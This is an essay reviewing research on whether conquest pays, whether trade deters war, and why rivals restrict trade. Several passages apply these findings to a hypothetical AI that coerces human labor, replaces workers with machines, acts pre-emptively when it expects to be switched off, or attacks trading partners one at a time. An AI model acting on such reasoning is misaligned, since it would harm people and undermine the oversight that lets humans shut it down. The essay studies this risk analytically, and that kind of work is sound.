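In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied what occupiers extracted from industrial societies between 1910 and 1989. He asked only whether an occupied economy yields more than it costs to hold, leaving out the cost of winning the war, sanctions by other countries and the territory's military value. He accepted that conquest usually loses money once the costs of the fighting and of rival states' reactions are included.

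Many scholars expected occupiers to lose money even on Liberman's narrower test. On this "quagmire" view, modern nationalism leads people to strike, sabotage and rebel until the occupation costs more than it brings in. Liberman answered that the amount of resistance depends on how ruthless the occupier is. A rich economy produces more that an occupier can take, and its people are easier to coerce. Few of them grow their own food, so the occupier can tell them to work or starve. Good roads, telephones and records make it easier to find and punish those who resist.

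Angell had noticed the same dependence and drawn the opposite conclusion. He wrote that a railway strike could threaten parts of an English county with famine within 48 hours, and he took this as a reason why nations couldn't harm one another without hurting themselves. But an occupier who controls the railway can use the threat of famine to get people to work.

Liberman measured what a conquest adds to the victor's strength by comparing the share of output the victor can extract from the conquered economy with the share it draws from its own. Suppose a country with an output of 100 devotes 40 to its war effort, then conquers a country with an output of 60 and extracts 12. It gets 40 per cent of its own output and 20 per cent of the other's, so each unit of the conquered country's output adds half as much to its war effort as a unit of its own. Liberman judged from his cases that one half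 was a conservative estimate.

The cases vary a good deal. The German occupation of Belgium from 1914 to 1918 brought no significant reward. Neither did the first phase of the occupation of the Ruhr, the German coal and steel region that French and Belgian troops entered in 1923 to collect reparations. Miners and railwaymen, supported by money from Berlin, refused to work for the occupiers until the German government called off the resistance that autumn. Liberman blames both failures on the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. That may be right, but it is hard to test without measuring ruthlessness separately from its results.

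Nazi-occupied Western Europe is his clearest example of successful exploitation, because the Germans suppressed most resistance and extracted a great deal. Japan's empire shows that an occupier can also build up an economy before extracting from it. The investment pays only if the empire lasts long enough. Japan held Korea for 35 years, but it held the South-East Asian territories it seized in 1941 and 1942 for less than four.

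The Soviet empire in Eastern Europe is the only case from after 1945, and the weakest one for Liberman's thesis. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that the Soviet Union took substantial resources from East Germany just after the war, but notes that it got very little from the other countries it occupied. He cites a RAND study that estimated the whole Soviet empire cost as much as 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that, or about 1.9 per cent of national product. A 1988 report that shocked the Soviet premier put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year.

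Liberman argues that the allies' own military spending was worth more to Moscow than the subsidies. Brooks doubts this, because after the interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia and martial law in Poland, Soviet commanders couldn't count on those countries' soldiers. Liberman also counts few of the Soviet troops stationed in the allied countries as a cost of keeping order, because they had to intervene on a large scale only three times. Brooks thinks people may have stayed quiet because the troops were there. Brooks's argument is stronger for the later decades, and Liberman wrote that his conclusions about the Soviet case were not definitive.

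Brooks also suspects that Liberman's sample favours his thesis, because it includes only cases in which the occupier won and gained enough control to start extracting resources. People who won't fight hard for their country before a defeat may not resist much after it. France fell in 1940 and proved easy to exploit, but Britain held out, and its people might have been much harder to control if the Germans had landed. Other countries might therefore yield less than France did. This matters less for estimating what conquerors gain in practice, since they often avoid countries that would be hard to subdue.

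### What occupied France paid

France made the largest payments that economists have studied closely. The "occupation charges" it paid Germany from 1940 to 1944 contributed significantly to the German war effort. In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) used a growth model to estimate that the payments required the French to cut consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years, or more than three years' worth of consumption in total. Germany also drafted French workers, and wage and price controls added substantially to the burden.

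France still owed much of the cost of the occupation after the Germans had left, because the collaborationist Vichy government had built up a large debt. Repaying it in full would have required large budget surpluses. Instead, inflation after the Liberation reduced the debt's real value, so people who had lent to the French state bore much of the cost.

These figures measure what France lost, which may differ from what Germany gained. They also depend on the model, though the published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), describes its estimates as lower bounds.

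According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Germany paid the Allies First World War reparations equivalent to 83 per cent of one year's GDP between 1923 and 1931, or roughly 9 per cent a year. Vichy France paid Germany much more, and much faster. Germany governed itself for most of that period and could bargain over its payments, while France had a German army on its soil. The three economists conclude that France's payments were probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact.

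Angell was wrong that tribute had become impossible. But he was partly right about how modern wealth works, because Germany got so much out of France by leaving a French government in place to raise the money. If Germany had just emptied the banks, nobody would have sent it another payment the next year. The French case also doesn't show that the war was profitable, since Germany lost all its gains and much more in 1945.

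### Why conquest may pay less than it used to

Stephen Brooks developed his 1999 article into a book, *Producing Security* (2005). He argues that the most advanced economies have changed so much since the Second World War that a conqueror would now get far less from them, even if nobody resisted.

One change is that more work now depends on knowledge. Stephen Van Evera had already argued that knowledge-based economies need free access to information, which an occupier would have to restrict to keep control. Liberman made the good counterargument that bar codes, video cameras and computer databases also help the police. Brooks therefore looks for reasons conquest might not pay even without open resistance.

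An occupier can ship grain or machinery home, but it can move only a small number of experts, as the Soviet Union did with German scientists after 1945. The machinery may be little use without the people who know how to run and repair it. Some of the most skilled people may also escape before the borders close.

New ideas also need investors willing to take risks, and few people will invest where the ruler may confiscate the profits. An occupier can't easily convince them that it won't, because nobody in the occupied country can vote it out or take it to court. It could pay for the research itself, but then it would have less to invest at home.

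Skilled work is also hard to supervise. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer who looks idle is thinking about a problem. Closer monitoring may make matters worse, because firms and countries with tight central control tend to produce fewer innovations. An occupied population could therefore stop inventing even if it never went on strike.

These losses build up over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an occupier takes 30 units a year from an economy whose output stays the same. If it values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, the occupation is worth 600 units today. If the economy's products go out of date and output shrinks by 5 per cent a year, the same share of output is worth only about 308. The decline makes little difference to a conqueror that wants tanks for a war next spring, but it matters to one that plans to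 stay for decades.

The second change is that firms have spread production across many countries. An invader that captured a car industry could once take over nearly everything needed to make a car. Now it might get only a gearbox factory. It would have to pay to build plants for the other parts, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad. It could try to sell the gearboxes to the company that used to own the factory, but that company would soon look for a safer supplier and stop updating the factory's technology. Financial wealth can leave even faster. When Iraqi forces searched the banks of Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money had already gone abroad electronically.

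Rosecrance's *International security and the virtual state* describes places such as Singapore, Switzerland and Taiwan that moved much of their manufacturing abroad and kept design, finance and marketing at home. An invader would capture the head offices but few of the factories. But this trend doesn't hold in every industry. Taiwan now makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and whoever seized its plants would hold something that nobody else could quickly replace. The invader would still need Taiwanese engineers and Dutch machines to keep the plants running.

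Companies in different countries also increasingly develop technology together. Brooks cites a study of information technology and biotechnology that found the average number of new agreements between firms rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. An invader might capture half of a joint project and lose access to the other half. It might also bomb a laboratory that its own companies relied on.

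Finally, firms can often buy what a conqueror would have to fight for. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. Brooks argues that the owner of a foreign company gets most of what conquest would bring, without paying for an army or an occupation. Unlike the other changes, this alternative makes conquest less attractive without making it less profitable.

Brooks says that none of his arguments is decisive alone and that there are too few cases for a strong test, because nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since these changes took place. He still expects a conqueror to gain something, but much less than in the past. His arguments apply to rich countries deeply involved in global production, and Brooks (2007), in *Introduction to Producing Security*, sees no basis for the same optimism elsewhere.

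### What a conqueror can take without help

Liberman and Brooks disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly discuss different kinds of wealth. An occupier can seize some kinds, but it can get others only if the people who produce them keep working.

| What the conqueror wants | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|
| Gold, food stocks and vehicles | Nobody's once it has seized them, but it can take them only once |
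| Land and minerals | Farmers and miners, though it can bring its own |
| Machines | People who know how to run and repair them |
| Taxes and levies | Officials to collect them and an economy that still works |
| Routine factory work | Workers, whom guards can watch |
| Research and new products | Researchers, investors and foreign partners, who are hard to watch or replace |

Wartime France yielded mainly levies and supervised work, which an occupier can get by threats. East Germany yielded most at the beginning, when there were still things to carry away. Brooks's arguments apply best to the last row and to machines that need expert care.

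An AI that needed human workers would face the same limits as a human occupier, but the strength of those limits would depend on the kind of work it needed. If it depended on people's discoveries, it would have good reason to leave them free, well paid and able to invest. If it could do its own research and needed people only to lay cables, repair pumps and dig up ore, the history of France would be a better guide than Brooks's theory. Manual work, where people may keep an edge for some time, is also the easiest kind to supervise. So an AI's need for people would not by itself protect them from forced labor.

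Advanced AI could also make a conquered economy easier to control. Liberman was writing about cameras and databases that human officials had to check. An AI system that could watch every camera and read every message would need far fewer guards, and one with engineering expertise might detect when an engineer was stalling. Sabotage would still be a risk, especially in places like chip factories, where a small error can ruin a whole batch.

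Most of the reasons conquest fails would disappear for an AI that could do without human workers. Strikes wouldn't hurt it, and neither would the loss of people's inventions. Angell's warning about destroying one's own market wouldn't apply either, unless the AI wanted something that people sold. The French figures would no longer be an upper limit on what a conqueror could take, because they show how much a victor can get while keeping the defeated society running. The Nazis treated the Slavic countries more harshly than France because Hitler planned to eradicate those states.

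An occupier would stop wanting workers once machines could do the same work for less than the cost of supporting and controlling the workers. Suppose an occupied country produces 100 units a year, its people use 40 to live and work, and controlling them costs 10. The occupier can take 50. If machines cost 60, the occupier would get only 40 by replacing the people, so it would keep them. If machines cost 20, it would get 80 by replacing them.

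In this example, resistance protects people only while the occupier has no good substitute for them. If strikes and sabotage raise the cost of control from 10 to 30, the occupier's take falls from 50 to 30. That might deter a human government from invading. But an AI that could replace the workers with machines costing 60 would now do better by replacing them, whereas it would have kept them when control cost only 10.

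Dispersed production would protect people for a while even from an AI that needed no workers, because other countries could refuse to sell it machines, chemicals and spare parts for the chip plants it had seized.

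## Do countries that trade more fight less?

A country that attacks a trading partner loses their trade. If leaders take this loss into account, pairs of countries that trade a lot should fight less often than pairs that trade little. Political scientists call this idea the liberal or commercial peace, and they have tested it on records of thousands of pairs of countries. Most studies find some support for it, but the results depend on how researchers measure trade and whether they also count each country's trade with other countries.

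### Why trade might prevent wars, or cause them

The simplest argument that trade discourages war is about opportunity cost. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, estimate that a military conflict cuts trade between the two sides to more than 35 per cent below its normal level, and that trade takes about 17 years to recover. A government that expects this loss has a reason to settle a dispute without fighting.

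The second argument is that economic ties help rivals judge each other's resolve. Governments often bluff in a crisis, so a rival can't easily tell which threats are serious. If a leader's threats frighten investors into moving their money abroad, and the leader persists anyway, the rival learns that the leader cares enough about the dispute to accept the economic loss. The two sides can then reach a deal without fighting to find out who is more determined.

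The political scientist Erik Gartzke made this case for financial markets in 2007, reporting that countries more open to global finance had fewer military disputes and that the well-known peace among democracies disappeared from his results once he accounted for this openness. Han replies in *The capitalist peace revisited* that missing data and modelling flaws weaken these results. Even without those problems, it would be hard to tell whether signals to investors kept the peace or whether countries with open financial markets had less to fight about.

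The third argument is that exporters, their workers and the banks that lend to them lose money in a war, so they press their government to avoid one. But firms that compete with imports may welcome a quarrel that keeps foreign goods out, so the effect depends on which groups the government listens to.

Other writers expect trade to lead to coercion or conflict. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when two countries trade, the one that depends less on the trade can coerce the other. Suppose that their trade is worth 1 per cent of one country's income and 20 per cent of the other's. The first can threaten to stop trading and demand concessions, and the second may arm itself or look for supplies it can control. Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin went further and argued that this vulnerability leads to conflict. Trading partners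 also have more to quarrel about, such as unpaid debts, tariffs and fishing rights.

Theory alone doesn't show which effect is stronger. *Globalization and Peace* (Schneider and Barbieri 1999), a review of the field, found that trade had a negligible effect on conflict in the newest formal models and made conflict worse in at least one important model.

### Two ways to measure dependence

Most of the studies count "militarized interstate disputes". These include threatening displays of force and limited attacks as well as wars, which researchers usually define as conflicts with at least 1,000 military deaths. Each observation is one pair of countries in one year.

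John Oneal and Bruce Russett's influential 1997 study, *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, covered the years 1950 to 1985. It found that pairs of countries with more trade relative to the size of their economies had fewer disputes. Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) covered 1870 to 1938 and found that closely linked pairs had more disputes. Her 14,341 observations included 270 disputes but only 14 wars, so her data provide much weaker evidence about what leads to war.

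The difference in period doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal (2003) studied fatal disputes from 1885 to 1992, a period that includes most of Barbieri's years. They found that economically important trade made these disputes substantially less likely.

A better explanation is that the two sides measured different things. Oneal and Russett divided the trade between two countries by the size of each economy. Barbieri divided it by each country's total foreign trade. The two measures are related by

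trade with the partner / output = (trade with the partner / all foreign trade) × (all foreign trade / output).

They can give very different pictures of the same relationship, as two invented countries show:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with its neighbour, as a share of output | 5% | 5% |
| All foreign trade, as a share of output | 10% | 50% |
| Neighbour's share of its foreign trade | 50% | 10% |

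The two countries depend equally on their neighbours by Oneal and Russett's measure, but by Barbieri's, A depends on its neighbour five times as much as B does, mostly because A trades so little with anyone else. If closed economies like A fight more for some other reason, a high share of trade will be associated with conflict even if the trade itself doesn't cause it. Gartzke and Quan Li argued that this partly explains the conflicting results. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, calls their formula very useful but replies that some of their conclusions hold only under very restrictive assumptions.

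Distance also affects both trade and conflict. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and have more borders and minorities to quarrel over. A study that ignores distance can therefore make trade look like a cause of conflict, and Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri left distance out.

### Which pairs of countries to compare

Most pairs of countries hardly trade and never fight. Nepal and Paraguay, for example, have little to sell each other and no practical way to go to war. Including thousands of such pairs in a study can make it look as if trading less leads to peace. Many researchers therefore study only "politically relevant" pairs, which share a border or include a major power.

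In a 1999 article, *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Oneal and Russett showed how much this choice matters. They repeated their critics' tests on data from 1950 to 1992 and found no relationship between trade and peace among all pairs, but among the politically relevant pairs, where the great majority of disputes occur, those that traded more had fewer disputes. Support for their view then grew as they replaced their critics' measures with the ones they preferred. This last step is less persuasive than the first, because each side got the result it expected from its own measures.

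### Does trade bring peace, or does peace bring trade?

Merchants avoid countries that may soon be at war, so peaceful pairs of countries would trade more even if trade had no effect on peace. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate the effect of conflict on trade from the effect of trade on conflict by estimating two equations together, one for each effect. They found that conflict reduced trade but trade didn't reduce conflict.

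Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that this result was puzzling. If war damages trade, and leaders care about that, then trade should make them at least a little more careful. They reanalysed the same data, adding the countries' sizes and the distance between them to the explanation of conflict, since large or neighbouring countries trade more and also fight more. With that change, they found that trade reduced conflict. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny argued the same year that this finding depends on how one treats distance and size, which trade figures one uses and what one counts as a conflict.

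A better approach is to find something that changes trade without otherwise affecting the chance of war. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, use the spread of cheap air freight. Goods from Lithuania to Iraq travel about 14,000 kilometres by sea but less than 3,000 by air, so better aircraft greatly shortened the effective distance between the two countries. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. The pairs that gained most did so because of the shape of coastlines, which has little to do with whether their governments got along.

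Feng and colleagues used this difference to analyse data from 1962 to 2014 and found that trade reduced both the probability and the intensity of conflict. Christopher Meissner, a member of the team, and Philip Luck write in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their risk of military conflict by roughly 30 per cent. More trade also makes governments less likely to see each other as enemies. The team got a similar result from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

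This is the strongest evidence so far that trade between two countries helps keep them at peace. But aircraft carry people as well as goods, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. If tourists, students and diplomats also travelled more between the pairs of countries that gained most from aviation, their travel may explain some of the 30 per cent.

Conflict can also reduce trade. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, found that armed conflict and trade disputes both reduce trade substantially, while routine diplomatic quarrels don't affect it. Retaliation adds to the losses over several months. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. If trade and peace support each other, a dispute that reduces trade also gives countries less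 reason to contain the next one.

### Trade with everyone else

The studies so far are about how much two countries trade with each other. Martin and colleagues add that a country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them.

In their model, two countries bargain over a dispute, and each knows better than the other how well it would do in a war. Having other trading partners makes each country less willing to compromise, because a war would cost it less trade. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, each expects to get half of it by fighting, and a war would cost each of them 20 in lost trade. Each would then accept any settlement worth more than 30 rather than fight. If other partners could replace most of the lost trade, so that a war cost each country only 5, each would insist on at least 45.

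Now suppose that the first country secretly has a better army and expects to win land worth 65. If war would cost it 20, it expects to gain 45 by fighting, so it accepts an even split of 50. If war would cost it only 5, it expects to gain 60 and demands at least that much. Its rival would concede no more than 55 and can't tell whether the demand is a bluff, since a weak country would make the same one. The same quarrel is therefore more likely to end in war when both countries can trade elsewhere.

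To test this, the three economists used about 224,000 observations from 1950 to 2000. They measured trade four years before each observation, so that a current dispute couldn't have caused it. They then calculated what would have happened in 2000 if trade had gone back to its 1970 level relative to output. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the yearly risk of a military dispute would have been:

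| Trade levels | Risk of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Trade between neighbours made disputes between them less likely, but the growth of their trade with the rest of the world more than cancelled this effect. Overall, thirty years of globalization raised the risk of a dispute between nearby countries by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effects were extremely small.

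The finding about trade with all other countries is firmer than the one about trade between the two countries. It held up in nearly every check, including one that compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years. The effect of trade between the two countries disappeared in that check. Martin and colleagues attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict, which would hide a real effect.

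Feng and colleagues' results suggest that something was indeed hidden. Between 1970 and 2000, trade between the typical pair of nearby countries rose by 154 per cent relative to output, which lowers the risk by only about 7 per cent in the table. If each doubling of trade reduced the risk by 30 per cent, the same rise would have lowered it by about 38 per cent. The two studies cover different pairs and use different methods, but a gap this large leaves the true size of the effect quite uncertain.

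Luck and Meissner conclude that broad efforts to reduce dependence on other countries will, on average, make conflict more likely. If Martin and colleagues are right, the choice of trading partners also matters. A country that stops buying from a rival and buys from friends instead loses a reason to keep peace with the rival, and gains partners whose trade would reduce its losses in a war. Thoenig has since built a model that lets economists count such changes in the risk of war alongside the ordinary gains from trade, in *Trade policy in the shadow of war* (2024).

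### Expected trade

All these studies measure past or present trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect. His trade expectations theory, which he set out in 1996 and developed in a 2015 book, combines the two older views. A country that depends heavily on trade has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue. If it expects its partners to cut it off, it may attack while it is still strong enough to take what it needs.

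Put simply, a country that gains G from continued trade, loses L if its partners cut it off, and thinks trade will continue with probability p can expect

p × G − (1 − p) × L

from staying at peace. L can be larger than G, because a country that has specialized may have closed the mines and farms it would need to live alone. Take two invented countries. The first depends heavily on trade, with G = 20 and L = 30. The second depends on it only slightly, with G = 4 and L = 6. Suppose a war would leave either of them 10 worse off.

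| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace to the heavily dependent country | Value of peace to the slightly dependent country |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 3 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −15 | −3 |

The dependent country has more to lose from war than its partner when trade prospects are good, but it is the only one of the two that would fight when they are bad. A study that measured only the level of trade would average these cases together and might find no effect.

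The theory explains conflicting results well, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe expectations directly. Copeland studied 40 great-power conflicts and used historical records to infer what leaders expected, including the leaders of Germany and Japan in the 1930s. But leaders who have decided on war often tell colleagues that foreigners are about to cut off their country's trade, whether or not they believe it. Historians who know that a war followed may also find pessimism in the records more easily.

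### 1914 and 2022

The First World War is the usual counterexample to the commercial peace. Trade had grown for decades before it, and Britain and Germany went to war even though they were among each other's best customers. Norman Angell had argued that a war between such countries would be futile.

The First World War is weaker evidence against the idea that trade reduces fighting than it seems. It began as a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and alliances and war plans then drew in the larger trading powers. Austria-Hungary had once bought most of Serbia's exports, but in 1906 it closed its border to Serbian livestock, and Serbia found buyers elsewhere. When the crisis came in 1914, the two countries therefore had less trade with each other to protect. Martin and colleagues later found that neighbours are most likely to fight when they trade less with each other and more with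 other countries.

This doesn't explain why Britain, Germany and the others let the conflict spread. Copeland argues that German leaders did so because they expected rival empires to shut them out of markets and raw materials. But they also feared Russia's growing army, and it is hard to say how much of their pessimism was about trade. One war can't refute the claim that countries that trade more fight less on average, since trade might prevent nine wars out of ten and fail to prevent the tenth. But this one shows that a war that trade fails to prevent can destroy far more than the records of minor disputes would suggest.

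Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raises a similar problem. The invasion fits the theory in one respect, because trade between the two countries had fallen steeply since 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and Ukraine had turned towards the European Union. It is harder to explain why Russia risked its trade with the rest of Europe, which bought much of its gas.

Russia's government may have thought Europe needed its gas too much to respond strongly. If so, dependence protected the attacker instead of the victim, as Hirschman would have expected. CSIS also lists Europe's reliance on Russian gas as an example of a weakness that another country could exploit. Trade expectations don't do much to explain the invasion. Russia had finished the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline to Germany in 2021 and was waiting for approval to use it, so its prospects for selling gas to Europe were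 fairly good. Trade deters leaders only if they value it more than what they could take by force, and Russia's leaders seem to have had aims in Ukraine for which they were willing to give up a lot of money.

### What could carry over to AI systems

The prospect of losing trade could restrain any agent that plans ahead and can't easily replace its partner. That could include an AI system, even one that doesn't resemble a government, if it wants what people sell. But by Copeland's argument, an AI that depends on people for chips and electricity has a reason to act against them this year if it expects them to cut it off next year. People who wanted to keep it peaceful through trade would have to convince it that the trade was likely to last, which is hard to do while keeping the option of switching it off.

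Martin and colleagues' result is the most worrying one if it also applies to AI. An AI with a million customers would lose very little by cheating or attacking one of them, unless the others stopped dealing with it. Countries mostly don't respond this way when another country is attacked. After a military conflict, a country's exports to the rest of the world showed no significant change, and its imports fell by only around 5 per cent. An AI that attacked everyone at once would lose all its trade, so if it expected bystanders to keep trading with it, it would do better to attack its partners one at a time. Martin and colleagues' model likewise predicts that globalization makes world wars less likely but local ones more likely.

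The argument about groups at home depends on governments hearing from exporters who want peace, and an AI with a single goal has no such groups inside it. The company that runs the AI may have customers and shareholders who would object to a conflict, but they matter only as long as the company controls the system. Signalling through financial markets also requires investors who can withdraw their money, and an AI that owned its own hardware might have none.

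The size of the effect is the part least likely to apply to relations between people and AI systems. The 30 per cent figure comes from pairs of countries that usually both survive their disputes, and neither country could replace the other's people with copies of its own. Disputes over borders and minorities also account for much of the risk of conflict between neighbours. Conflicts between people and AI systems would probably be about other things, such as access to chips or who may shut a system down, and one side might not survive to trade again.

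## Why do rivals refuse trade that would enrich both?

Trade can restrain rivals only if they agree to trade, and governments sometimes block deals that would make both sides richer. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, although American firms wanted to sell them and Chinese firms wanted to buy them. Ricardo's theorem doesn't explain such restrictions, because it leaves out what a rival could do with its share of the gains.

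### Gaining less than a rival

Suppose a deal would give country A 10 and country B 14. If A cares only about its own income, it accepts. But A may also care about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with a rival. If it subtracts k times B's gain from its own, the deal is worth

10 − 14k

to A, which refuses when k is greater than 10/14, or about 0.71. B values the deal at 14 − 10k, so it refuses only if its own k is above 1.4. B could also rescue the deal by handing over 2, which would leave each side with 12. A would then refuse only if k were above 1, so some deals that fail over relative gains may just be badly divided.

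The political scientist Joseph Grieco made the original case that such worries block cooperation. In *Cooperation among Nations* (Grieco, 2018), first published in 1990, he calls states "defensive positionalists" because they fear falling behind their partners. He tested the idea on the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979 with six codes on trade barriers other than tariffs, such as customs valuation rules. He traced some later quarrels between the United States and the European Community over the codes to worries about who would gain more.

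Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's work, gives his formula as U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between them. If A gains 10 and B gains 14, A refuses when k is above 2.5. The two formulas agree, because a k of 2.5 gives B's gain 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, times as much weight as A's own. Grieco expected k to be low among long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher for a state in decline or where a partner could easily turn its gains into military strength.

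Nobody can observe k, so one can explain almost any refusal afterwards by supposing k was high. A government that complains about its partner's gains may also just be bargaining for a better price. There is some direct evidence about voters. Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a survey experiment, run during the trade war between China and the United States, which found that when both sides gain from trade, people want their own country to gain more. But what people tell a survey may differ from what a government does when real money is at stake.

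### Two rivals or many

In 1991, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when a state has several rivals. In a simple version of his reasoning, state A compares its gain with the average gain of all its rivals. If A trades only with B, the other rivals gain nothing, which lowers the average.

| Number of rivals | Average gain of A's rivals | A refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|
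| 1 | 14 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.57 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 7.14 |

Refusing may also help another rival. Suppose A has two rivals, B and C, and B will make the same deal with C if A turns it down. If A refuses, it gains nothing, while B gains 14 and C gains 10, an average of 12. If A accepts, it gains 10 and its rivals gain an average of only 7, so A should accept however high k is.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated this result in print. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of answering it, and Snidal offered a further proof that didn't depend on the disputed assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argued that the result still relied on two inaccurate assumptions, one of which was that states compare gains in absolute amounts. A gain of 14 may worry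 A much more if it goes to a small, fast-growing country than if it goes to a large one that isn't growing fast.

Snidal accepted that concern over relative gains can prevent two rivals from cooperating. That case could matter for AI, where two countries lead and each cares mainly about the other.

### When a richer rival might attack

Robert Powell showed, also in 1991, that A may refuse the deal even if it cares only about its own wealth. In his model, this depends on whether the losses from fighting are small enough to make force worth using.

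Suppose A and B each start with 100, the winner of a war takes everything, and each has an even chance of winning. Attacking gains neither side anything on average, so any cost of fighting is enough to deter both. After the deal, A has 110 and B has 114. Now suppose B's lead raises its chance of winning to 60 per cent. B can then expect about 134 from a war (60 per cent of the combined 224), which is 20 more than it has in peace.

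If war would cost B more than 20, B stays peaceful and A can safely take its 10 from the deal. If war would cost each side only 5, B attacks, and A can expect to end up with about 85, less than the 100 it had before the deal. A therefore refuses, unless B can solve the commitment problem by binding itself not to attack.

The example assumes that a small lead in wealth gives a large lead in war. If m is 2 in the formula for decisiveness from the economics of conflict, a side with 114 wins only about 52 per cent of the time against a side with 110. Any war that cost B more than 2 would then be a mistake. One deal rarely changes the balance of power much, but a lead can grow if the same side keeps gaining more.

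A can also respond by arming itself. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, points out that trade still leaves a state better off as long as it doesn't have to spend its entire gain on its military. If B spends a fifth of its 14 on weapons, A can match that 2.8 and keep 7.2. A loses its whole gain only if B spends 10 or more. If B spent 5 per cent of its gain, a more ordinary share, its gain would have to be twenty times A's to leave A with nothing. Morrow concludes that relative gains shouldn't block trade even between rivals.

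This objection is strong for ordinary goods. Even the highest of the earlier estimates put the gains from all American trade at 8 per cent of GDP, so trade with one rival would usually add less than that, and the gains would come over years in which the other side could respond. The objection is weaker for goods whose military value far exceeds their price.

### Trade that arms the partner

Joanne Gowa gave a different reason for governments to interfere with trade. Trade lets a country produce the same goods with fewer workers and materials, and it can use what it saves for its military. The effect on its trading partner's safety is called a security externality, which is good for the partner if the two are allies and bad if they are enemies.

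Private firms have little reason to consider whether their sales strengthen a rival country's military. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The firms kept the profit, while the harm fell on every country that had to track Soviet submarines. A government may therefore block a sale that would benefit both buyer and seller.

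If Gowa is right, allies should trade more with each other than enemies do. She and Edward Mansfield tested this in 1993 on trade between pairs of major powers over the eighty years from 1905, allowing for the size of their economies and the distance between them. They found that alliances had a large effect on trade, and a stronger one when two great powers dominated the world, as in the Cold War, perhaps because allies were then less likely to change sides.

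Later studies didn't always find this. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) explains the inconsistent results by separating alliances that promise military help from looser agreements. Major powers with defence pacts traded more with each other, but those with only looser agreements traded no more than those with no alliance. This fits the theory, since A has little reason to welcome B's strength if B hasn't promised to use it for A. But countries that trade a lot may form alliances to protect that trade, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the alliances caused.

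Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, doubted that governments would restrict much trade for these reasons after the Cold War. When alliances shift easily, a country can't be confident that reducing trade with one state will make it safer. Refusing to trade may also make a possible enemy more hostile.

### Making others dependent

The theories so far imply that a state should want its partner to gain less. Albert Hirschman's 1945 book gives a large country a reason to want its partner to gain more. He argued that trade adds to a country's power through a supply effect, which comes from importing things useful in war, and an influence effect, which comes from other countries' fear of losing the trade.

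The more a partner gains from trade, the more it loses if the trade stops. In the earlier example of a tiny Portugal and a large England, Portugal got nearly all the gains, so England would lose almost nothing by stopping.

Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with the countries to its south-east. By 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Germany often paid more than world prices for crops. The high prices drew farmers into growing what Germany wanted, which made it harder for them to find other buyers later. They also gave exporters a reason to urge their government to stay on good terms with Germany.

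Hirschman measured such dependence by squaring each partner's share of a country's trade, adding the squares and taking the square root. A country that does 80 per cent of its trade with one partner and 10 per cent with each of two others scores 0.81, while a country with ten equal partners scores 0.32.

This index can miss dependence on a single product. A country with ten equal partners may still get one essential part from only one of them, and that part may be so cheap that it hardly shows up in the trade figures. In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states use their positions in networks to gain power over others. Many global networks run through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the Belgian organization through which banks send one another payment messages. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, or use it as a chokepoint by cutting others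 off. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 on the European Union's orders, which made it hard for Iran to receive payment even from countries that wanted its oil.

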